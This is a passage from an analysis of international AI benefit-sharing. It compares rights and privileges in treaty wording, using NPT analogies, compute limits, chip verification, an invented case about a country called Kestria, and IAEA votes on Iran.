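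The speeches showed the same separation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77, Türkiye or Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centred AI grounded in human-rights law, although Uruguay did not mention human rights when speaking for the Group of 77. Several of the governments most willing to use the language of rights were potential donors, and they mainly described how AI should treat people, while the potential recipients mostly spoke of development.

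The scholars still regard universal access, along with governments' ability to set conditions on it, as the theme most likely to produce commitments. Others in Geneva asked for more than the co-chairs recorded. The South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, wanted a framework that "facilitates benefit-sharing among all stakeholders" (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). António Guterres called for more access for the billions of people excluded from the technology, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

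The dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs come from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which voted for China's peaceful-uses resolution in 2024, and South Korea, which voted against it.

### Three things to share

Researchers have gone into more detail than governments. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide what a country could receive into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. The main recipients would be low- and middle-income countries, defined as those with a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023.

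Resources include computing power, data, training for engineers and information about how to build models. The main reason to share them is what Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. A country that only rents foreign systems has little influence over how they work, and the owners could use its dependence to extract political concessions. Computing power and skilled engineers would let the country build its own systems, but they would also be the most worrying resources to share with a government that wanted to use AI to attack others.

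Access means letting people use systems that others have built, through applications, paid APIs for software developers, or open models that anyone can download. This is the quickest way to bring AI to schools and clinics, and companies already provide much of this access for profit. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that formal sharing might be redundant if the market spreads the benefits anyway. The market will not do so everywhere, because some people lack the electricity, internet connections and devices needed to use AI.

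Sharing money could mean cash transfers, a global development fund, or shares in AI companies. The case for it is strongest if AI replaces workers on a large scale. Many poor countries compete in world markets by offering cheaper labour, and that advantage would shrink if machines did the work. The profits would go mostly to the owners of AI, few of whom live in those countries. Payments might make up for the closure of a garment factory in a way that access to a good chatbot would not.

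Some of these benefits are easier to withdraw than others. A company can end a paid connection within minutes. Chips already delivered stay where they are, although the supplier can refuse replacements and technical support. A fund can stop future payments but cannot easily recover money that a government has spent. Nobody can take back an open model that people have already downloaded. So a treaty that called a paid connection a right would still leave it easy to cut off, and attaching conditions to an open model would not stop it from being an entitlement in practice.

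AI companies already refuse access to some countries. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela or parts of Ukraine. Google and Anthropic excluded a similar set of countries. No international agreement had promised those countries access, so the companies were not obliged to explain their refusal.

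### Access as a bargaining tool

The most direct argument for conditions is safety. Some dangers from AI, such as cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons, can cross borders, so every country gains if all follow common safety rules. But each country may be tempted to leave that to the others, particularly if it thinks the rules would hold back its own AI industry. To counter this, Dennis and colleagues propose giving access only to countries that join an agreement and follow its safety rules. They compare this to the Grand Bargain in the NPT and cite a proposal modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

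They write that bargains of this type have succeeded elsewhere. The nuclear record is more mixed, since the parties to the NPT still disagree about what the treaty promised them.

An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. Suppose a government values the offered access at $100 million a year and expects joining to cost $60 million in inspections and abandoned projects. It gains by joining only if it thinks the access is more than 60 per cent likely to arrive and continue. Now suppose that, as a member, it could gain $30 million by secretly breaking the rules. If it thinks a breach has a 50 per cent chance of leading to suspension, its expected loss is $50 million, which outweighs the gain. At a 20 per cent chance, the expected loss is only $20 million, so it gains by cheating.

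Calling access to AI a right might make a government 75 per cent confident, rather than 55, that it will receive the benefits, which would be enough to bring it into the agreement. It might also make the other members more hesitant to suspend anyone, which would weaken the agreement once it was in force. A conditional privilege has the opposite effects. The best wording therefore depends on whether the greater problem is getting countries to join or getting them to comply.

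Sharing might also persuade a country not to join a race to build ever more powerful systems, since it would receive part of the gains anyway. But this depends on what others share. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between the leader and a rival, so a rival that had stayed out of the race joins because it now has a chance of winning. Sharing money would probably carry less of this risk, though a government could spend it on chips.

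Governments might share AI, and set conditions on its use, for reasons besides safety, such as winning diplomatic support, gaining customers for their companies, or persuading other countries to enforce export controls against a rival. China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and offered AI infrastructure and products to developing countries. The United States launched a partnership in 2024 with pledges of $100 million, a little under two-thirds of what the IAEA spent on technical assistance that year. A recipient may find it hard to tell whether a condition on such an offer is meant to prevent harm or to keep out a competitor.

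*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, tries to combine sharing with control. It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The plan joins three policies: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology along with the skills to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The intended recipients are the countries of the "Global Majority", a term that largely overlaps with the Global South, and the paper sets out what those countries would need to be ready.

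"Conditions of safety" could mean that a country loses its share if it behaves badly, or that some dangerous capabilities are never shared with anyone, however well they behave. A government could accept the second rule and still regard everything else as an entitlement. In their abstract, Adan and colleagues do not commit to either meaning or to any procedure for withdrawal.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* presents some ideas from a workshop at Oxford that would largely avoid the problem of withdrawal. One is a public infrastructure for AI modelled on India's digital payment system. It would offer datasets, inexpensive basic models and connections for software developers as public goods, which countries could adapt for health, farming and schools. Once a ministry had its own copy of a dataset or model,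 it would no longer depend on the giver's approval. The givers would also lose their leverage, so such a scheme suits only systems that are safe in anyone's hands.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, which the draft treats as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The halt could last for decades.

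The central rule limits the computation that anyone may use to train a model. Training runs above 10^24 (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations would be illegal. Those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. To enforce this, members would locate existing AI chips, track every new one from the factory and check how they are used. Export controls would stop chips from leaving the monitored system.

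Members would receive security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", which covers running today's models and training small ones, so a hospital could keep its diagnostic software. A country outside the system could not lawfully buy advanced chips from members. It might also face sanctions and visa bans, and members would be prepared to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to cover the whole world and count on the influence of the two leading powers to bring in reluctant states.

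Their reason for demanding universal coverage is practical. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. If they are right about the danger, leaving out a single capable country would defeat the purpose.

The terms are nevertheless much harsher than those of the NPT, which leaves non-members free to develop nuclear energy on their own. Under the draft, the coalition would try to enforce the limit on computation even against states that stay out, so access is a reward for accepting a limit that also applies to non-members. A member that stopped complying would presumably be treated as a non-member, losing access to new chips and facing the same penalties.

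The training limit applies equally to all members, so it does not create two classes of state as the NPT does. But existing models would remain in use, including some trained with more computation than the limit allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times the permitted amount, and an open model from OpenAI with about five times. Anyone can download those two, but other powerful models are private, and their owners would keep something that no newcomer could lawfully build. The date of the agreement would then work rather like the NPT's 1967 cutoff, though for companies' products instead of weapons.

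Countries would have very unequal control over the rules. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, and others with significant power could join later. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the terms quickly, which matters if better methods make smaller training runs dangerous. But a developing country could join expecting a certain use to be allowed, and the council could then forbid it. An amendment to the NPT at least needs the approval of a majority of all its parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

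### Empty promises and disguised control

People who want safety conditions can fairly object that the existing entitlements deliver little. The covenant is binding but assigns few duties to foreign governments. In 78/311, the Compact and the New Delhi declaration, governments state aims and leave the means to volunteers. Organisations from the developing world share part of this complaint. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre asks governments to implement their commitments, "backed by financing & measurable progress".

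A voluntary scheme also gives recipients very little protection against withdrawal, because the donor can leave without finding a breach, holding a vote or giving a reason. A contract that suspends access only after a proven violation would be safer for the recipient, even if the voluntary scheme has no conditions. A developing country might therefore do better with clear terms that also bind the donor than with a generous declaration.

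Supporters of safety rules also object that, under an unconditional right, a government that used the most capable systems to attack power grids would still be entitled to them. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities. This is a strong argument against unconditional access to the most dangerous systems, but a much weaker one against an unconditional right to translation software or a share of the profits.

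The opposite complaint is that conditions control countries while appearing to help them. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, cites an analysis of website traffic by the American think tank RAND, in which American companies received about 93 per cent of visits to the main language-model sites in August 2025 and Chinese companies about 6 per cent. Under almost any agreement that made access conditional, these two countries would supply the technology and probably do much of the judging about who qualifies. The Group of 77 objected to this in Geneva, arguing that AI governance cannot succeed if only the countries with the greatest capabilities shape it.

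Dennis and colleagues make the case for bargaining but take the complaint seriously. If a country reorganised its schools and hospitals around foreign AI and the supplier then broke its promise, the country would be worse off than if it had never accepted. They also give examples of terms that would keep a recipient dependent, such as a ban on building competing models or a requirement to use the provider's cloud services. Similar problems arose under the Clean Development Mechanism, a climate scheme in which rich countries earned credits by funding projects in poorer ones. Its technology transfers often came with intellectual-property clauses that kept recipients from adapting the technology.

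Such terms have nothing to do with safety, and an agreement could rule them out while keeping other conditions, as Cameroon proposed for the IAEA's assistance. Conditions that serve both safety and the supplier's interests are harder to deal with. A rule that a country may use powerful models only through a foreign company's servers lets the company watch for misuse, but also keeps the country a customer. Dennis and colleagues observe that people who want self-determination see the power to apply such pressure as a danger, while people pursuing geopolitical goals may see it as an advantage. They expect that any such scheme will need ways to hold those sharing the technology to their commitments.

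## How an AI benefits clause could be worded

Researchers who want safety conditions on AI benefits have mostly not said how a treaty would word them. Article IV is the obvious model. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as the part of the NPT most relevant to sharing AI, with recipients accepting safety standards and avoiding certain uses in return.

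Article IV works, as far as it does, because inspectors can check peaceful use by counting nuclear material, Article II forbids something recognisable (nuclear weapons), and governments control the trade. A drafter who borrowed its wording for AI would need a substitute for each.

### What would play the part of enrichment

During training, chips process data to adjust an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training with uranium enrichment, because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments might regulate. The paper adds that the comparison is inexact. Chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium because they carry out the process, and the material they process is data, which an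 inspector cannot weigh.

An inspector could count computing operations instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends the count as an indirect measure of danger. It is objective, and regulators can act on it before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests of finished models find only the dangers testers thought to look for.

But nobody knows which operation count matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Diplomats argue over Iran's enrichment level, but they do not disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much uranium a bomb needs.

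The appropriate limit also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After five years at that pace, a training run of about 4 × 10^21 operations would match one of 10^24 today, and their draft treaty would not require anyone to monitor the smaller run. They therefore propose to restrict research into better training methods as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation. Either way, a state could agree to one limit and later be bound by a much stricter one, so a right that depended on the limit would need a rule about who may change it and with how much notice.

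Chips are a better match for nuclear goods because they are physical and expensive, and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using this concentration in an NPT-like agreement that would restrict chip access for countries outside it.

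The draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a finer distinction. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but there would be no such presumption for the machines that make chips. Chips go out of date within a few years, whereas a country that acquired a chip factory could leave the treaty and keep producing them. Nuclear suppliers draw a similar line when they sell reactor fuel but not enrichment plants.

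Sastry and colleagues expect chips to be harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because chips are not radioactive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

Model weights have no good nuclear equivalent. They are a file, and once a developer publishes it, a moderately skilled person can run or adapt the model without the huge cost of training it. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, compares weights to the encryption software whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s. Published weights are one of the few ways for a country with little computing power to run AI on its own machines. Since nobody can take back a downloaded model, a benefits clause that promises weights cannot provide for suspending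 access to them.

### A forbidden object that nobody can point to

Article II of the NPT forbids nuclear explosives, and a test makes it clear that a state has built one. The line between peaceful and military use is less clear for the technology behind them. Japan has reprocessed fuel for civilian reactors, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) overlooks this when it treats reprocessing as unique to bomb-making and says that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, while AI has none.

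Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit looks the same from outside as training one for crime, because the hardware is identical and at most the code and data differ. Shavit still finds the nuclear comparison encouraging, because inspectors faced a similar problem with centrifuges. But inspectors can infer much more about purpose from the enrichment level of uranium than from the number of operations used to train a model. A model that designs medicines and a model that designs poisons could take the same amount of training, and they could even be the same model.

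The phrase "for peaceful purposes" would therefore do little to restrict governments in an AI treaty. Almost any government could claim that its training run was peaceful, and inspectors would struggle to disprove it.

Scher and colleagues try to ban superintelligence, which they define for legal purposes as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then don't have to prove intent, but the rule is harsh on a government that only failed to seek authorisation.

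A milder solution is to leave purpose out of the clause and make the right depend on duties that inspectors can check, such as declaring large training runs and allowing site visits.

### Whether anyone could check

No agency inspects AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material, but researchers have worked out how parts of such an inspection could be done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method by which the operator of a known computer cluster could show an auditor that no undeclared work had run there. The method does not cover finding undeclared clusters. Nuclear inspectors also have trouble finding undeclared sites, as the secret plant at Natanz showed.

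Hidden clusters would be harder to find than hidden enrichment plants. Koopmanschap and Barten measure clusters in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for its building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every site of this size or larger in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container. Even a cluster of 100,000 might escape notice if its owner tried to hide it, though Koopmanschap and Barten think that would be difficult.

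The size of a ceiling on the operations in a run affects how hard it is to enforce. An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would complete a run of 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks and a run of 10^27 in more than sixty years. Inspectors could probably enforce a ceiling of 10^27 with satellites and sales records, but a ceiling of 10^24 would need informants as well.

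Sales records help identify who owns AI chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, still enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000 chips each.

Weak verification would damage any conditional right. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security arrangements and concluded that inspection powers were essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such powers, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed it. If a treaty made AI benefits depend on duties that nobody could check, states that cheated would keep their benefits, and honest states could lose theirs because of an unproven accusation.

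### Companies and rival suppliers

Private companies sell nuclear reactors too, but governments license every export and usually sign an agreement with the buyer's government first. A ministry that uses an advanced AI model may have only an account with a foreign company. The company can close the account over a late bill, a change of strategy or a suspicion of fraud.

A treaty binds the governments that join it, and international law does not normally treat a private company's decisions as acts of its government. If a treaty gave a country a right to model access and a company then closed that country's account, the company would have broken no treaty, and its government might not have either. The Carnegie Endowment paper concludes that any system resembling the IAEA and the NPT would have to specify the legal responsibilities of the big technology firms. A benefits clause could do this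 by making the supplying government responsible for ensuring access, either by buying it or by passing a law that requires companies to honour the agreement. Either would be a larger commitment than any nuclear supplier accepted under Article IV.

The same paper argues that strict nuclear conditions held because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted them, which left buyers with no other source. This is an oversimplification, since West Germany agreed in 1975 to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology. But competition among suppliers is likely to be a bigger problem for AI. If American suppliers suspended a country, Chinese companies might replace them within days, or vice versa. A suspension would hurt only if the main suppliers had agreed in advance to respect it.

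Some critics would drop the nuclear model for these reasons. The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the model inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Its advice about sectors is useful for wording a clause, because a right to AI for reading medical scans is much easier to define than a right to AI in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and defends it as useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

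### An invented case

The country, the agreement and the three clauses that follow are inventions for illustration. No government has proposed them.

Kestria is a middle-income country that has joined an international AI agreement. The agreement gives it 500 advanced chips, which its hospitals use to read scans, and gives its ministries and universities access to advanced models on a foreign company's servers. Article 2 requires members to declare any training run above 10^24 operations, and Article 3 requires them to admit inspectors.

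An engineer tells the inspectors about a warehouse containing 2,000 undeclared chips. They visit and learn that the government used the chips for a run of 3 × 10^24 operations, which took about five weeks. The government replies that it was training a model to teach children in the Kestrian language and that an official forgot to file the declaration. The inspectors find no sign of a weapon, and the hospital chips were not used in the run.

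Articles 2 and 3 are the same in every version of the agreement. Only Article 4, on benefits, changes.

### A bare inalienable right

*All parties have an inalienable right to the AI benefits listed in the annex.*

This clause does not let the suppliers suspend anything, so they have to rely on the general law of treaties. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach allows the other parties to suspend a treaty with the offender, in whole or in part, if they all agree. One government may act alone if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of every party. Lawyers usually associate this last ground with disarmament treaties, in which one state's cheating makes restraint dangerous for the others. An agreement to limit AI training might qualify. Even then, the suppliers would have to argue that a single undeclared run of this size was serious enough,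 and they would normally have to give three months' notice.

Suspension may therefore be lawful, but nobody can be sure in advance. Each supplying government decides for itself whether to suspend, and Kestria can challenge the decision in court only if both sides have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The suppliers would carry the burden of proof, since international courts normally require a party to prove the facts it alleges. The inspectors' report proves that the run took place, but it is harder to show that the breach was material.

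The strongest-sounding clause gives the hospitals little protection. It covers scan-reading and the ministries' chatbots equally, so if the suppliers win the argument about Article 60, the text gives them no reason to keep providing scan-reading when they cut off the chatbots. Kestria would have to rely on something outside the agreement, such as the human-rights covenant's protection of its people's health.

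Kestria can argue that its right is "inalienable" and that Article 4 does not mention the duty to declare. It can also accuse the suppliers of a worse breach than its own, as Iran has done. A state can still forfeit an inalienable right, but under this wording the suppliers have to explain that while Kestria's hospitals are losing their chips.

### A right with stated duties and a judge

*Parties have a right to the AI benefits listed in the annex, in conformity with Articles 2 and 3. If the Board finds, by a two-thirds vote, that a party has breached either article and has not put matters right within 60 days, it may suspend benefits other than those needed for medical care. It shall restore them once inspectors confirm that the party complies.*

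Suspension is lawful here if the Board follows these steps. Suppliers may not act until the Board decides. The inspectors must prove that the undeclared run took place, but not why. Kestria then has 60 days to show that it has declared the run and placed the warehouse under inspection. If it does, it loses nothing. The clause also fills two gaps in Article IV by naming the inspection duty and specifying how a state regains its benefits.

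If Kestria refuses, its ministries lose the advanced models but its hospitals keep their chips. The hospital exemption is riskier than its nuclear equivalent. A radiotherapy machine cannot enrich uranium, but the 500 hospital chips, running at full speed, could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 23 days. The Board could keep the exemption safely only if inspectors could see what the chips were doing, and a government that had just refused inspection might refuse that too. Suppliers could instead offer to read the scans on their own servers, which would protect the patients but leave Kestria more dependent on them.

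Kestria can still dispute the facts, the procedure and the severity of the penalty, or complain that the Board ignored a similar breach by a richer country. Its best argument may concern the Board's membership. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would begin with only the United States and China and would judge violations by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself or a friend. Kestria would have no seat and no veto, and could reasonably call that arrangement unequal.

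Drafters can also choose the timetable. In the same draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, because AI projects can move quickly. Sixty days would be fairer to a state that broke the rules by oversight, but would give a state that broke them deliberately time to finish another run. Gomes suggests a middle course for a similar body, which would start with compulsory repairs and closer monitoring and move to suspension only if the breach continued. Gomes would also require several parties to authorise any remote shut-off of chips, possibly through cryptographic signatures, so that no single government or manufacturer could do it. This would make it harder for a supplier to act before the Board does.

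### A privilege the supplier may end

*Suppliers may provide the AI benefits listed in the annex to any party and may end them at any time.*

Suspension and permanent withdrawal are both plainly lawful. The supplier, whether a government refusing an export licence or a company closing an account, does not have to prove anything or give a reason. In practice, Kestria has to persuade the supplier to turn the service back on.

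Kestria would keep only the benefits that the supplier cannot withdraw or chooses not to. It keeps any models it has downloaded, and it would keep the hospital chips unless they need renewed permission to run. Gomes describes chips that check a licence without an internet connection and slow down or stop when it expires. A supplier could use such chips to withdraw the use of hardware already in Kestria.

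Kestria cannot claim that the suppliers broke the agreement. It can rely on its purchase contracts, if they promise a notice period, and on the human-rights argument about hospitals. Otherwise, it can only appeal to the suppliers' decency or turn to a rival supplier.

### If the engineer was wrong

Suppose instead that the warehouse was empty and the engineer had a grudge. With a conditional right, the inspectors would report finding nothing, the Board would have no breach to vote on, and the benefits would continue throughout. With a bare right, a supplier that had already cut Kestria off would have broken the agreement, but no body could order it to restore service. With a privilege, the supplier could admit its mistake and still refuse to resume. It could also have ended the benefits over an unrelated trade dispute.

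The second wording therefore best protects a state that has done nothing wrong and gives the clearest grounds for acting against one that has. It is also the hardest to carry out, because it needs inspectors who can find hidden clusters and a Board whose judgments other governments will accept. A treaty could use it for hospital computing and treat access to the most capable models as a privilege, which would limit how much the inspectors had to get right.

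| | Bare inalienable right | Right in conformity with stated duties | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is suspension lawful? | Arguable, under the general law of treaties | Yes, after a finding and a chance to comply | Yes, at any time |
| Who decides? | Each supplying government, or all the other parties together | The Board, by two-thirds | The supplier, which may be a company |
| Who must prove what? | Suppliers must prove a material breach | Inspectors must prove the run; Kestria must then show that it has complied | The supplier need prove nothing |
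| What survives? | All benefits, unless the suppliers' legal argument succeeds | Hospital computing | Downloaded models, and chips that need no renewed licence |
| What can Kestria argue? | The right is inalienable, and the suppliers are in breach | The Board was biased, or the penalty was too severe | Contract terms and the harm to patients |

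## Whether governments of the Global South would see suspension as illegitimate

A suspension can be lawful and still look illegitimate. If the Board in the Kestria example cut off the country's advanced models under a clause that allowed it, Kestria would have little legal basis to object. Other governments could still think the decision was wrong and respond by selling Kestria chips, voting against the next suspension or leaving the agreement.

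Legitimacy here means the belief that a body has the right to decide. People can hold that belief while disliking a particular decision. A tennis player may be sure the umpire got a call wrong and still accept the umpire's right to make it.

### Consent, procedure and equal treatment

Scholars usually trace belief in an institution's legitimacy to consent, fair procedure and equal treatment. A government that has joined an institution has some reason to accept its decisions. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, argues that this consent is not enough, because strong states can make staying out so damaging that a weak state has no real choice. The paper adds further tests, such as whether the institution follows its own rules and whether outsiders can find out enough to check its work. The same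 doubt about consent would apply to an AI agreement if its members had nowhere else to get advanced systems.

In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the lawyer Thomas Franck argued that governments obey international rules without being forced to because they feel a pull towards rules made through a process they accept. The pull is stronger when a rule is clear and similar cases are treated alike. On this account, the IAEA board's leniency towards South Korea in 2004 would have weakened its finding against Iran a year later, even though the finding was correct.

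Governments of the Global South might judge the suspension of AI benefits in either of two ways. They might see the loss of a "right" as a wrong and the loss of a "privilege" as a disappointment, in which case rights language would make any suspension harder to defend. Or they might mostly judge who suspended the benefit, on what evidence, and whether a richer country would have been treated the same way. No AI agreement has suspended anyone yet, so the evidence has to come mainly from nuclear and trade disputes.

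### How developing countries voted on Iran

The IAEA board's repeated votes on Iran are the best test, because the text of Article IV stayed the same throughout. In this table, developing countries are the board members from Africa, Asia and Latin America, except China, Japan and South Korea.

| Vote | Whole board: for, against, abstaining | Developing countries: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
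| September 2005, finding of non-compliance | 22, 1, 12 | 6, 1, 10 |
| February 2006, report to the Security Council | 27, 3, 5 | 10, 3, 4 |
| June 2025, finding of non-compliance | 19, 3, 11 | 4, 1, 10 |
| September 2026, report to the Security Council | 23, 3, 8 | 8, 1, 8 |

In September 2005 Argentina, Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru and Singapore voted for the finding, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005). Venezuela voted against it, and the abstainers included Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa. China Daily's *IAEA resolution clears way to refer Iran to Security Council* (2005) reported that diplomats took the votes of India, Peru, Singapore and Ecuador as a sign of some support among developing nations.

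The votes were similar twenty years later. In June 2025 Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco voted for the finding and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to PanARMENIAN's *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025). Paraguay and Venezuela had no vote. Of the eight developing countries that voted on both occasions, six voted the same way each time, while Ghana and India moved from support to abstention.

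Most developing countries on the board declined to condemn Iran, but hardly any defended it. Their abstentions are hard to interpret, because a government may doubt the evidence, want to give negotiations a chance, or prefer not to annoy either Iran or the United States. Abstaining also has few consequences, because the board counts only votes for and against. A vote in favour is not always a judgement about Iran either. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat*, observers thought that India's vote in 2005 reflected its new relationship with the United States.

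The votes on reporting Iran to the Security Council fit the label hypothesis less well. Reporting is a graver step than a finding because it can lead to sanctions, yet more developing countries supported it both times. Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, along with China and Russia, abstained in September 2005 and voted in favour in February 2006, as the second tally in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) shows. The treaty's wording did not change in those five months, but Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz and restarted enrichment research, and the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on a common approach. Egypt, another new supporter, had obtained a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

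Much the same happened in 2026. The board had criticised Iran twice in 2024, by 20 votes to 2 in June and 19 to 3 in November, with 12 abstentions each time, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* and *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. In November 2025 it voted 19 to 3, again with 12 abstentions, to demand an account of Iran's uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 9 September 2026 the same 35 members voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 in favour and 8 abstaining.

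Diplomats did not publish the names, but Xinhua reported that all eight abstainers were developing countries and named Brazil, Egypt, India, South Africa and Thailand. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) reports that one member could not vote because it was behind on its payments. A Philippine government announcement, *Philippines Elected to International Nuclear Body*, lists almost all of the board's members for that year. Only 15 of them were developed or eastern European countries other than Russia, so at least eight of the votes in favour came from developing countries.

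So four states that had earlier abstained supported a harsher measure, even though the United States and Israel had bombed Iran in the meantime. By then Iran had refused inspectors access to the bombed sites for more than a year. It had also fired missiles and drones at Gulf states, and these attacks may have mattered as much as the refusal of inspections, because Saudi Arabia and Jordan were on the board.

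### What the objectors objected to

The governments that opposed the September 2026 resolution objected mainly to how it came about. China's representative called the two rounds of strikes on inspected sites the root cause of the breakdown in co-operation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026). China, Russia and Iran jointly said the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's mission complained that the board had voted instead of reaching a consensus, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Its ambassador said the war made safe access impossible.

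These are complaints about procedure and equal treatment, and news agencies reported no argument based on Article IV at that meeting. Iran often makes that argument elsewhere, so it may have judged that the procedural complaints would persuade more board members.

The Security Council's votes a few years earlier support the same conclusion. In December 2006 Argentina, the Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Peru, Qatar and Tanzania all voted for the first sanctions on Iran, which passed unanimously. South Africa, which had abstained twice on the IAEA's board, voted for the next round in March 2007. The main break came in June 2010, when Brazil and Turkey voted against new sanctions. A few weeks before, they had persuaded Iran to send some of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for its research reactor, and thought the Council should have given that arrangement a chance. Both governments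 accepted that the Council could impose sanctions but thought it should not do so then.

In April 2021, member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights in the organisation. They did so under a treaty that also protects peaceful uses of chemistry. At least 34 of the votes in favour came from governments other than the 53 that regularly oppose China's peaceful-uses resolutions.

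### Voting for the right and against the violator

Governments' statements about the right to peaceful technology poorly predict how they vote when a state breaks the rules. The UN General Assembly's record shows that in November 2024, 13 of the 15 developing countries that would vote on Iran in June 2025 supported China's peaceful-uses resolution in committee, recognising an "inalienable right of all States" to technology. India abstained and Argentina voted against. In the June vote, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco, all among the 13, voted to find Iran in non-compliance. Nine of the others abstained, and only Burkina Faso voted in Iran's favour.

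Most of these governments evidently saw no contradiction, since a government can believe both that everyone has a right to peaceful technology and that Iran has not honoured its obligations. A government can also sign a general declaration without consequence, whereas a vote on Iran may affect its oil supplies or its relations with Washington. The board's votes are therefore better evidence of what governments would do if an AI agreement suspended a member, while the declaration is better evidence of what they would like in principle.

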